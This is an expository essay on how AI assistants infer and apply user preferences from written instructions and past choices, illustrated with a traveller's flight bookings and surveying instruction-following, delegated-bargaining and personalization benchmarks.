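Ana's note contains a reason, which neither her CP-net nor her utility function can record. She can also write an exception in a few words, such as "By day for work, unless I'd have to get up before five", whereas the CP-net would need a new attribute for the departure hour and more rows in the table for the time of the flight. Words such as "I'd rather", "I want" and "never" give a rough idea of how firm a preference is without Ana having to assign it a number. She can also mention things that nobody thought of when listing the attributes, such as wanting to avoid airports where she has to take a bus between terminals.

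But the words in a note have no fixed meaning. "By day" may or may not include a flight that leaves at 4 p.m. and lands at 11 p.m. Whoever drew up Ana's table had to settle that question, but a model reading a note has to settle it again for each booking. If the developer replaces the model, the same note can lead to different bookings.

Some tests measure how much models differ in interpreting the same words. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether identical answers met written criteria, such as keeping to a certain tone. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points but hardly changed how the models ranked. In *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a test of everyday tasks for AI agents, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human judges 80.1% of the time and GPT-5.1 63.8%. An assistant booking a flight must also decide whether something fits a description,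 though booking is a different task from judging a finished answer.

A note also has no check for contradictions. If Ana forgets that she prefers direct flights and adds "always take the cheapest flight" in March, the file will store both sentences. A program can test a CP-net for contradictions. Ana could add which sentence takes priority, but models don't always handle such additions well. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected instructions from real AI agents and found that about a quarter contained clauses about other clauses. The models they tested generally did worst when such a clause required them to follow only one particular requirement out of several.

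Nor does a note show what is missing. An unfilled row in a table is visible to anyone who looks, and a program can list all the unfilled rows. Ana's note would look just as complete without its last sentence. (Turning the note into a table is one way to find such omissions.)

### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that leave things out. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing more terms takes time and money, and a court couldn't verify some terms.

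In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because social norms and the law supply the missing term and the worker knows roughly what other people would say about a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to draw on the same norms.

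Language models can partly fill in the terms an instruction leaves out, because the text they learn from is full of norms about what people want. This helps most with terms that nearly everyone would fill in the same way. Almost nobody wants a broken vase, but norms don't settle whether Ana should change planes to avoid a night flight.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a rule for interpreting incomplete instructions. Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, lets an agent do what the principal's words and conduct express or imply, along with whatever is needed to achieve the principal's aims. What the agent may do depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and aims when acting. If the agent knows what the principal means by an expression, that meaning applies.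 Otherwise, the agent must interpret it as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty.

If Ana once told her assistant that landing at ten in the evening is fine, this settles what she means by "by day", whatever the phrase means to other people. If she has never discussed it, a reasonable travel agent who knew her reason might well book the evening flight. Later information matters too. If she asks for the noon flight to Tuesday's meeting and the assistant, before paying, sees an email cancelling the meeting, it is no longer reasonable to think that she wants the ticket, even though her words haven't changed.

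This is close to reading her instructions as evidence, with two differences. First, an agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions, so it can't ignore a clear one because it has thought of something better. Second, the standard is what a reasonable person would understand, not what is most probably true of this principal. If an agent reasonably misunderstands an unusual principal, the agent still had authority to act, and the principal is bound by the purchase. The rule gives people with unusual wishes a strong reason to spell them out.

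The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so Ana's assistant is not an agent in this legal sense. Developers could still adopt the rule as a standard. But the rule depends on the agent reliably following instructions once it has understood them, and language models don't always do that.

### How often models follow the text

Three of the four sentences in Ana's note are conditional. Qi, Peng and colleagues measured compliance with conditional clauses separately from plain ones. They gathered 707 instructions from 50 AI agents in actual use, with an average of 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. A plain requirement might be to include a certain keyword, and a conditional one to include it if the answer is longer than 100 words. The results for some of the models were these:

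| Model | Plain requirements met | Conditional requirements met | Instructions followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 21.9% |

No model did better than DeepSeek-V3 on conditional requirements or than QwQ-32B on whole instructions.

To find out why conditional clauses were harder, the researchers took the ones that four of the models had failed to follow, deleted the "if" part and tested the models again. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition held. In the rest, it still failed without the condition.

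These scores count only conditions that were met. They would detect an assistant that overlooks Ana's preference for day flights on a work trip, but not one that wrongly applies it to a family trip.

The models did much better, often scoring above 80%, on requirements that the instructions conveyed only through examples. It might therefore help Ana to add a flight or two she was happy with to her instructions. But many of the test's examples showed the format of an answer, which may be easier for a model to copy than a person's taste.

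All of these models are old. The newer GPT-5.6 did well on the explicit requirements in the TREK trip-planning tests. More recent tests of instruction following don't report results for conditional clauses separately, but they do show where models still fail. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations in which a user states up to three formatting requirements along the way. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the requirements in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. With three requirements, most models' success rate was only about a third of their rate with one. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones, so forgetting wasn't the problem. The requirements were deliberately awkward, such as using each of several words a set number of times, and the low scores are weak evidence of how models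 would handle bookings. The effect of combining requirements is more relevant, because a flight has to suit Ana in several respects at once.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found that the scope of a requirement also matters. Models drafted documents under requirements that applied either to a single section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on single-section tasks and 0.71 on whole-text tasks, even though the whole-text tasks had far fewer requirements. No model scored above 0.85 on whole-text tasks. If the same is true of bookings, Ana's assistant might do better with her preferences sorted under "work trips" and "family trips" than with one list of rules and conditions.

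Models are also sensitive to phrasing. On IFEval, a widely used test of simple instructions, the best models score almost perfectly. When researchers repeated the test with slightly altered prompts, scores fell by as much as 61.8% of their original value, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026). GPT-5's fell by 18.3%, the smallest drop of any model. *Instruction Capacity* also describes a simple remedy for prompts with many requirements: repeat the instruction at the end. In many cases this brings compliance back to 90–100%. An assistant could put Ana's note after the list of flights as well as before it.

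*Test, then Route* (2026) supports the distinction between misjudging a condition and failing to act on it. The study examined rules of the form "if P then A, otherwise B", such as flagging an order that exceeds a limit and approving it otherwise. The models first tested the condition and then selected the action, and the first stage worked similarly across languages and types of condition. The study didn't cover combined conditions or free-form answers, and Ana's assistant would have to handle both if she took her family along to a conference.

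### Two tests of delegated bargaining

Most of these tests have a right answer that a program or judge can check. Two experiments instead studied what happens when people write instructions, agents act on them and money changes hands.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them over a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a custom prompt for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

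Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these two runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

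Instructions to bargain in a friendly or tough way had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who asked for a tough approach got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to around $1. Buyers who asked for a tough approach paid slightly more than others, if anything. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions, since one whose owner asked it to act like an exasperated cowboy did so throughout.

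One employee's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard that he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste very well, but he would have known that he already had one. A short interview is unlikely to cover everything a person owns, and nothing in the resulting prompt would have shown the agent that a fact was missing.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer and one for a seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide if they agreed and nothing if they didn't. Participants earned a bonus based on their agents' share, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Everyone had the same goal and the same facts,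 so if instructions only passed on a goal, the results should have differed only by chance.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained directly with each other in the same setting, and they varied with who had written the prompts. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained about 63%. Using better models made little difference. Human negotiators often agree to split the difference, which keeps their results closer together. According to Imas, the agents didn't do this unless told to.

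Imas and colleagues also describe a prompt as an incomplete contract, but one that lacks the usual incentives to make up for its gaps. An employer can use a commission to get a salesperson to pursue aims that the contract doesn't spell out. A commission doesn't motivate an AI agent, so its behavior depends almost entirely on the prompt's wording and how the model interprets it. They call the resulting risk *specification hazard*.

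### Why the results differ

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding on bargaining style is somewhat in tension with that of Imas and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Anthropic had Claude sort the interviews by whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining, and compared the two groups. Imas and colleagues looked at every difference between the prompts, including opening offers, concessions and when to walk away. A prompt can matter a great deal even if its tone doesn't. In Project Deal, the aggressive sellers' instructions also included higher asking prices, which accounted for most of the extra $6. If Ana's assistant ever has to haggle, knowing the most she is willing to pay would probably help it more than a request to be tough.

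Project Deal was also too small to rule out a large effect of bargaining style. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of about $4. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers $3 per item, more than using Opus saved them, without the experiment detecting it. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own style, and those who chose to be aggressive may have differed in other ways.

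The prompts were also written differently. In Project Deal, Claude questioned the employees and so had some control over what went into the prompts, which may have evened out differences in how well people write instructions. In the car experiment, people wrote the prompts themselves, so the results reflected what Imas and colleagues call *machine fluency*, the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own goal. Each agent in the car experiment also had a single opponent and a large sum to divide, whereas an agent in Project Deal that asked too much for a $12 item could easily lose the buyer to another seller.

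Other evidence suggests that prompts matter when people compete to write good ones. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes an open competition in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the competition, with 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations, showed the strategy in the prompt to be a central driver of results. But people who enter a prompt-writing competition probably try far more strategies than someone selling a used bicycle.

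In the podcast interview, the economist Andrey Fradkin objected that a personal assistant would pass the job to a specialised bargaining agent, which would make the details of the prompt less important. Imas agreed that developers could design systems this way. He called his result an existence proof, and doesn't claim that delegated bargaining will always depend so much on who writes the prompt. A specialised agent could make up for Ana's lack of bargaining skill, but it would still have to learn from her what a day flight is worth to her.

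## Recorded choices compared with written instructions

Ana's past bookings record her choices without any extra effort from her. The agent in *Behavior2Trip* (2026) draws up travel plans from a user's past clicks, favourites and bookings, without asking for anything more.

An assistant can paste such a history into a language model's prompt and have the model predict what the person would pick next. Or it can fit a utility function, which means finding the numbers that make the observed choices most likely.

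Fitting needs some allowance for error, because people don't choose with perfect consistency. If a day flight is worth d dollars more to Ana than an overnight one and costs c dollars more, a common rule puts the chance that she books it at

P(day) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − c)/s)),

where s is larger the more erratic her choices are. Suppose that on three work trips she paid $30 extra to fly by day, paid $60 extra, and then refused to pay $90. With s at $10, these choices are most likely if d is about $75, and the chance that she would pay $70 extra next time is about 63%. A language model that reads the same three bookings has to reach some such conclusion without the formula.

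### Thirteen lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared choices with written instructions in an experiment on lotteries. US adults recruited online chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt for an AI agent, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these answers to test the agents. Their bonus could depend on what the agents picked for them, so they had a reason to write a good prompt. After Ellis and Huang excluded people whose prompts were uninformative or contained pasted text, 267 participants remained.

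Two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.5, tried to match each person's new choices. One saw the first 13 choices and the other saw the prompt. The table adds three comparisons:

| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A utility function fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

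The gap between choices and prompts is statistically significant but small. Out of 13 new choices, the agent with the old choices matched about 9.6 and the agent with the prompt about 9.2. An agent with no information about the person matched about 8.5.

The fitted function used one number for the person's aversion to risk, plus an allowance for error. Its match rate was not significantly different from that of the agent that read the raw choices, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. So for a short list of simple choices, it hardly matters whether the assistant fits a function or lets the model read the list.

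How an assistant uses a record of choices may matter a good deal when the history is long. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, simulated users who made 500 routine requests each, such as ordering a cappuccino without naming one of six coffee apps. When each user had one favourite app per category, GPT-5.2 chose correctly on 64.8% of test requests when given a full log of how often each app had been tried and had been right. Choosing from a plain table of success rates, with the model used only when a request named an app, was correct on 86.8%. Counting suits this simulation because the users' tastes depended only on the category. It would work as well for Ana's bookings only if the assistant kept separate counts for work and family trips.

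Ellis and Huang also gave the agent fewer choices. Two harder choices were informative enough to equal the written prompt, but two easy ones, where one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, brought the match rate only to 68%. The same should hold for flights. If Ana books a direct day flight with an aisle seat that is also the cheapest on offer, the assistant learns nothing about her trade-offs. If she once changed planes to avoid a night flight at the same fare, the assistant learns something about a comparison that her CP-net leaves open.

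### What people leave out when they write

The prompts that Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices. Claude had the same information and instructions as the participants, so text can evidently convey most of the information in the choices, and the participants' prompts did worse largely because of what they wrote. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Participants used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude wrote about "expected value".

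Ellis and Huang's second piece of evidence is that the two agents' match rates were closer for people whose prompts resembled Claude's. This evidence is much weaker, because the similarity explains only about 1% of the variation in the gap between the match rates, and the relationship is borderline statistically significant.

The quality of a summary also depends on who writes it. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached 71% using prompts it had written, no better than with the participants' own. Using Claude's prompts, it reached 74%.

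Other work suggests keeping the original choices even when a good summary exists. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) had a model infer simulated users' writing preferences from examples of their work. The inferred descriptions captured tone better than the raw examples did, but were worse at capturing format, such as the style of a screenplay. Using both worked better than using either alone.

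Summaries can also make an agent inconsistent, so that it might book Ana the right flight one week and the wrong one the next. In *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents order deliveries and book travel for simulated users whose preferences they must work out from old conversations and behaviour logs. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, ran each task four times. With a model-written summary of the history, one agent succeeded at least once on 61% of the tasks but succeeded all four times on only 7%. With the full history, the figures were 59% and 13%. Lu and colleagues argue that a summary makes the agent reconstruct the user's choice afresh on every run.

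### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Recorded choices had a larger advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences don't fit standard utility theory. For example, someone might choose a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30, even though the second pair of options only divides both chances by four.

No expected-utility function allows both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first answer means that

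u($30) > 0.8 · u($40).

Multiplying both sides by a quarter gives

0.25 · u($30) > 0.2 · u($40),

so the person should have preferred the $30 again. Switches of this type are named after the economist Maurice Allais. Ellis and Huang's first 13 pairs used these probabilities, among others, and gave each person four opportunities to show such a pattern. A quarter of the participants never did, and 23% did so three or four times.

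Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. The gap between the agents grew from about one point, which was not significant, for people who showed none of the patterns to about seven points for people who showed all four.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch have more to explain. Someone who fits the standard theory only has to convey an attitude to risk, while someone who switches also has to convey how the appeal of a prize changes with its probability. The instruction "I prefer the safer bet" predicts their first choice correctly but not their second. The list of choices contains both answers, whether or not the person noticed the pattern. Some people who switch may be answering carelessly, which would make them harder to predict from any record, but that doesn't readily explain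 why predictions from their prompts suffered more than predictions from their choices.

### When the two records disagree

The averages hide large differences between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, prompts gave better predictions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

People could not tell which group they were in. Before making the new choices, each participant picked one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out better, which is statistically no better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was in their expectations. Those who chose the prompt tended to think it was better when it was actually worse, and those who chose the data were right on average that it was better but greatly overestimated the difference. However, there were only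 13 choices to predict, so a single lucky match that nobody could have foreseen could decide which agent counted as better.

An assistant could use both records. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the new choices, and since every choice had two options, one of them was right each time. Given the overall match rates, the agent given the recorded choices must have been right in about 56% of these disagreements. When the agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. Disagreement between Ana's note and her bookings would therefore be a useful sign that neither is reliable for that choice.

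Models differ in how they resolve conflicts between recorded choices and written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang link this difference to how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation. A developer can instead set a rule for such conflicts, as Gan and colleagues did when they let an explicit request override the user's habits.

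### From lotteries to flights

The three-point lead of choices over prompts probably wouldn't carry over to Ana. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and some were the same pairs with ten times the stakes. The lotteries differed only in prizes and probabilities, and the screen showed participants statistics such as the average payment. Nobody chose for work on one occasion and for family on another, so stating a condition in a prompt could not have given it an advantage.

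Ana's note should be most useful for preferences that depend on conditions. Her seat preference reverses between day and overnight flights, much as the lottery players' preferences reversed, but she knows this about herself and can write it in one sentence. A few bookings that don't record the purpose of the trip would reveal little about her preferred flight time.

The lottery record was also unusually complete, because it listed the option each person turned down. Ana's receipts list only what she bought, so they don't show whether she flew overnight to a meeting by preference or because the day flights were full. An assistant that does the searching itself can save the alternatives along with her choice, but one that starts from old confirmation emails can't recover them.

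The finding most likely to carry over is that people describe their trade-offs poorly. Ana may well write that she prefers to fly by day for work, but few people would think to add how much they would pay for it. They may also be unaware of some of their patterns, such as going to great trouble to save $20 on a $60 fare but not on a $900 one. A few past choices that involved a real sacrifice could supply this information. People also judge poorly whether their written instructions or their recorded choices serve them better. That finding should carry over too, and it is a reason for the assistant not to make Ana pick one.

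How much either record adds will depend on the model. The 65% baseline came from Claude's defaults for choosing lotteries, and models' defaults for purchases vary widely. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same hotel-booking tasks in New York City, and the average nightly price they chose ranged from $247 to $393. Ana's history will improve a model's choices less if its defaults already suit her.

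### Stating the preference before acting

An assistant that has only a record of the person's choices can also write down the preferences it infers before it acts. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues) tested this with simulated household robots. An instruction such as "prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash or cut the apple and where to put it. The model received three unlabelled episodes of the user's earlier behaviour and had to plan the new task, in a different room, as that user would want it done.

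The models planned under three conditions. They went straight from the episodes to a plan, or stated the relevant preference first and then planned, or received the correct preference from the researchers. The score is the number of actions that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the plan into the right one, so lower is better:

| Model | Straight to a plan | Preference stated first | Correct preference given |
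|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading a log of actions | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, watching video | 16.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

Both models recovered about 72% of the performance they lost by not being told the preference when they stated it before writing the plan. Most of this gain came from looking for a preference rather than from writing it down. When the researchers told Gemini to work out the preference silently and output only the plan, its score still improved, falling to 10.1.

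Earlier episodes helped most with preferences that were hard to guess from common sense. GPT-5.5 identified 92% of preferences about where things go and how to handle them when it saw the episodes, and 82% when it didn't. For preferences about the order of tasks, its accuracy was 78% with the episodes and 19% without.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The prompt for stating the preference listed every possible preference, while the prompt for planning directly did not, so part of the improvement may come from the list. The preferences were also synthetic, and the researchers picked out the relevant episodes in advance. Ana's assistant would have to find the relevant trips in years of bookings, and nobody could give it a complete list of what she might want. But it could start from a short list of attributes like the one in her CP-net.

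Another advantage of a stated preference is that Ana can correct it. She can check a sentence like "On work trips you pay up to about $75 more to fly by day" in a few seconds, which she can't do with a prediction that a model makes directly from forty old bookings.

### Mistakes and habits

A serious objection to learning from choices is that choices depend on more than preferences. Ana may have misread a departure time, taken the first flight in the list because she was in a hurry, or kept using one airline because her employer's booking site put it at the top. An assistant that copies her bookings will repeat these choices even when they don't reflect her preferences.

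The match rate doesn't show when an agent is copying someone's mistakes, and an agent that avoided those mistakes would score worse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that the measure is doubtful when people's true preferences are unclear, for example when someone is tempted by an immediate reward.

Fitting a utility function deals with part of the objection. Random slips tend to cancel out over many choices, and the allowance for error keeps one odd booking from counting too much. But a consistent slip looks like a preference. If the booking site always lists one airline first and Ana tends to pick the top result, the fitted function will show that she likes that airline.

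Even careful people in experiments are less consistent than such models assume. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examined hundreds of experiments in which people both chose between lotteries and stated what lotteries were worth to them. Across a whole group, the choices looked largely consistent with stable preferences. Once the analysis included each person's own stated valuation, the choices often no longer looked consistent. This is a reason not to take any single choice at face value, but it is hardly an argument for written instructions, since the valuations were statements too.

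The assistant can better separate preferences from accidents by checking each preference it infers against several past choices. In *PREDICT*, the model did this and dropped the preferences that the examples didn't support on average, which improved results modestly on every task. If Ana took a window seat on only one of twelve day flights, this check would stop the assistant from concluding that she likes window seats by day. It would not stop the assistant from concluding that she prefers the airline her employer's site favours, because all twelve bookings would support that conclusion.

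Lu and colleagues have a model attach notes to each inferred preference, giving the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and whether it is still current. The model can then avoid treating a gift for a friend as the user's own taste, or letting a one-off order affect later ones. Compared with the same method using plain text, the notes raised accuracy on questions about users' preferences by only one or two percentage points. On the VitaBench tasks, one of the two agents tested did better with plain text, succeeding in all four attempts on 17% of tasks, compared with 13% with the notes.

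Some of what the assistant needs to know isn't in the log. According to *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), human travel agents ask clients to recount memorable moments from past trips, then work out from the stories what they want. Ana's assistant could ask whether she would take last March's overnight flight to Boston again. If she says she took it only because the day flights were full, the assistant should stop counting that booking as evidence that she likes to fly at night.

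## When a stated preference applies

Ana's assistant can misapply an accurate record of her preferences. Suppose she asks it to book her mother, who has a bad knee, an overnight flight. Ana still likes a window seat on overnight flights, but her mother will probably want the aisle.

In Ana's list, context is a condition inside the preference. She prefers day flights for work and overnight flights with her family, and a table with the trip's purpose as a parent has a row for each. With her mother's ticket, context instead determines whether Ana's preference applies at all. Context can also mean the other options on offer. Ana might choose the cheaper of two flights, then switch to the more expensive one when a third flight appears that costs even more, and no fixed ranking of flights can produce that switch.

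The assistant could handle the ticket for Ana's mother as an ordinary condition if the table had an attribute for who is travelling. But Ana would have to think of that attribute beforehand, and the circumstances in which a preference doesn't apply are far more varied than the purposes of her trips. A preference can also apply only in part. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts requests by whether a past preference should dominate, play a supporting part or be ignored. Ana's liking for direct flights should dominate when she asks for the easiest way to Chicago, carry some weight when she wants ideas for a long weekend, and be ignored when she asks how much baggage her ticket includes.

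### Jokes in official letters

In *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote formal letters for people whose stored preferences often didn't suit the occasion. The researchers made up 10 user profiles, each with about 152 attributes, including five writing preferences such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The 39 settings each paired a recipient with a task, such as a consular officer and a visa renewal. A joke is unsuitable in such a letter, though bold type may be fine. Three of the researchers separately labelled which preferences suited which setting, and the benchmark includes only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 3.3 of a user's five preferences were unsuitable.

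The benchmark has two measures:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences that the letters followed / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences that the letters followed / all suitable preferences

A model that follows every preference scores 100% on both, and a model that ignores them all scores 0% on both. The ideal is 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The table gives the results for four large models, first with the standard prompt and then with an added instruction to include only preferences that suit the task and suppress any that would violate its norms:

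| Model | Misapplied | Appropriately applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Appropriately applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

Of the ten models tested, only the small Mistral 7B misapplied fewer preferences than GPT-5.2, at 38%, and Mistral also ignored half of the preferences that were suitable. One model's letter to a tenant screening company described the user's rental history section as "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention".

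All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these mistakes or the suitable preferences that models left out. Ignorance of the norms doesn't explain them either, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. The added instruction didn't name the unsuitable preferences, so the model must already have been able to identify most of them. The standard prompt described the stored memories as things that "should be considered" in constructing a response, which a model could easily take as an order to use them all.

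Yoon and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for following preferences and rarely teaches them when not to apply one. Letting a model reason before it wrote made it follow more of the suitable preferences but also misapply more of the unsuitable ones. In one reasoning trace, the model treated the unsuitable preferences as a checklist to complete. With the added instruction, the reasoning version of one Qwen3 model misapplied fewer preferences than the version without reasoning and followed more of the suitable ones. But DeepSeek V3.2's misapplication rate was still 41%, so a better prompt isn't a complete remedy.

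### Deciding and writing at the same time

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) provide another part of the explanation in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*. They studied four open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, partly on the *BenchPreS* cases. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to say whether each one applied. But when it had to write the letter, it followed those same preferences so closely that it scored 9.44 out of 10 for leaking them.

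Models were often worse at deciding whether a preference applied when they then had to write the response in the same reply. Ministral 3 8B correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to write the response. Wrong decisions that the model followed were nearly always more common than right decisions that it failed to follow.

A model in this position might no longer be able to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Or it might still be able to, but lean towards applying everything. To find out which, Jang and colleagues computed a score for each preference,

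s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each label. A loss of discrimination would make the scores of suitable and unsuitable preferences overlap more. The overlap hardly changed, but the scores rose. For Ministral 3 14B the average rise on the *BenchPreS* cases was 2.44. A preference that starts at −2 has about a 12% probability of the label "apply", and after such a rise the probability is about 61%. The prompt only had to mention that a personalised answer would follow, and the scores rose before the model had written any of it. When the prompt asked for a fixed phrase instead of an answer, the effect almost disappeared.

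The simplest remedy is to have the model decide which preferences apply in a separate call, and then give it those decisions when it writes. This cut Gemma's leakage score from 9.44 to 1.06, and the model followed suitable preferences as well as before. The improvement was smaller on cases from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, where the score fell from 8.30 to 5.23 for preferences that users had stated outright. Ana's assistant could likewise decide which of her preferences apply to a trip before it chooses flights or writes to the airline.

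### Newer models

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who accepts only single-origin, hand-poured coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. In one situation the user's wristband has plenty of credit, and in the other it has only enough for coffee from the self-service urn.

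The models first chose among four ready-made replies, then wrote their own. A pair counts as a success only if the model handles both situations correctly:

| Model | Success when choosing a reply | Success when writing one | Followed the preference in both situations when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
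| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply both times. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user who had little credit to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, helped less than it had in *BenchPreS*. GPT-6 Astra's success when writing rose only from 17.9% to 26.8%. The cases are probably harder than those in *BenchPreS*. Most people know that a joke doesn't belong in a letter to a court, whereas in the coffee example the model has to work out what the user can buy from the credit on a wristband.

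The scores for writing may also be too harsh. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a reply covered both possibilities without choosing, although such a reply could be useful to someone who will read it. A language model judged the rest, and such judges make mistakes. In *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), people recognised 94.4% of the replies that failed to use a suitable preference, but the best AI judge recognised only 63.9%. The AI judges often mistook this error for the use of an unsuitable preference.

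The scores for choosing a reply are the better guide for an assistant that picks a flight from a list. Even on that task, the best model failed on a third of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply based on the preference in 76.4% of the situations that called for it and in 11.5% of those that didn't. If it made the same mistakes with Ana's flights, it would miss a preference she wanted applied more often than it would apply one it should have ignored.

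### Matching preferences to contexts

In all these tests, the model was given the preference. An assistant that learns from Ana's earlier trips must also work out which preference applies to which kind of trip.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tests whether a model can infer which preference applies to a new request. It uses 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In each conversation, a simulated user asks for help, mentions a relevant circumstance, and gradually reveals a preference through feedback. For example, a researcher who has had disagreements with Dr. Chen wants to emphasise classical methods in their joint papers, but computational methods in papers with Dr. Park. If the new request mentions Dr. Chen, the model has to infer the preference for classical methods. A third of the histories include a conflicting preference from another context, and another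 third include a preference that the user has since reversed.

The researchers scored each answer by breaking the true preference and the model's version into short checklists. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the true preference, and recall is the share of the true items that the model's version covers, with a partial match counting as half. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49% and a recall of 65%, so about half of what it inferred was wrong or irrelevant. No other model's precision was above 42%.

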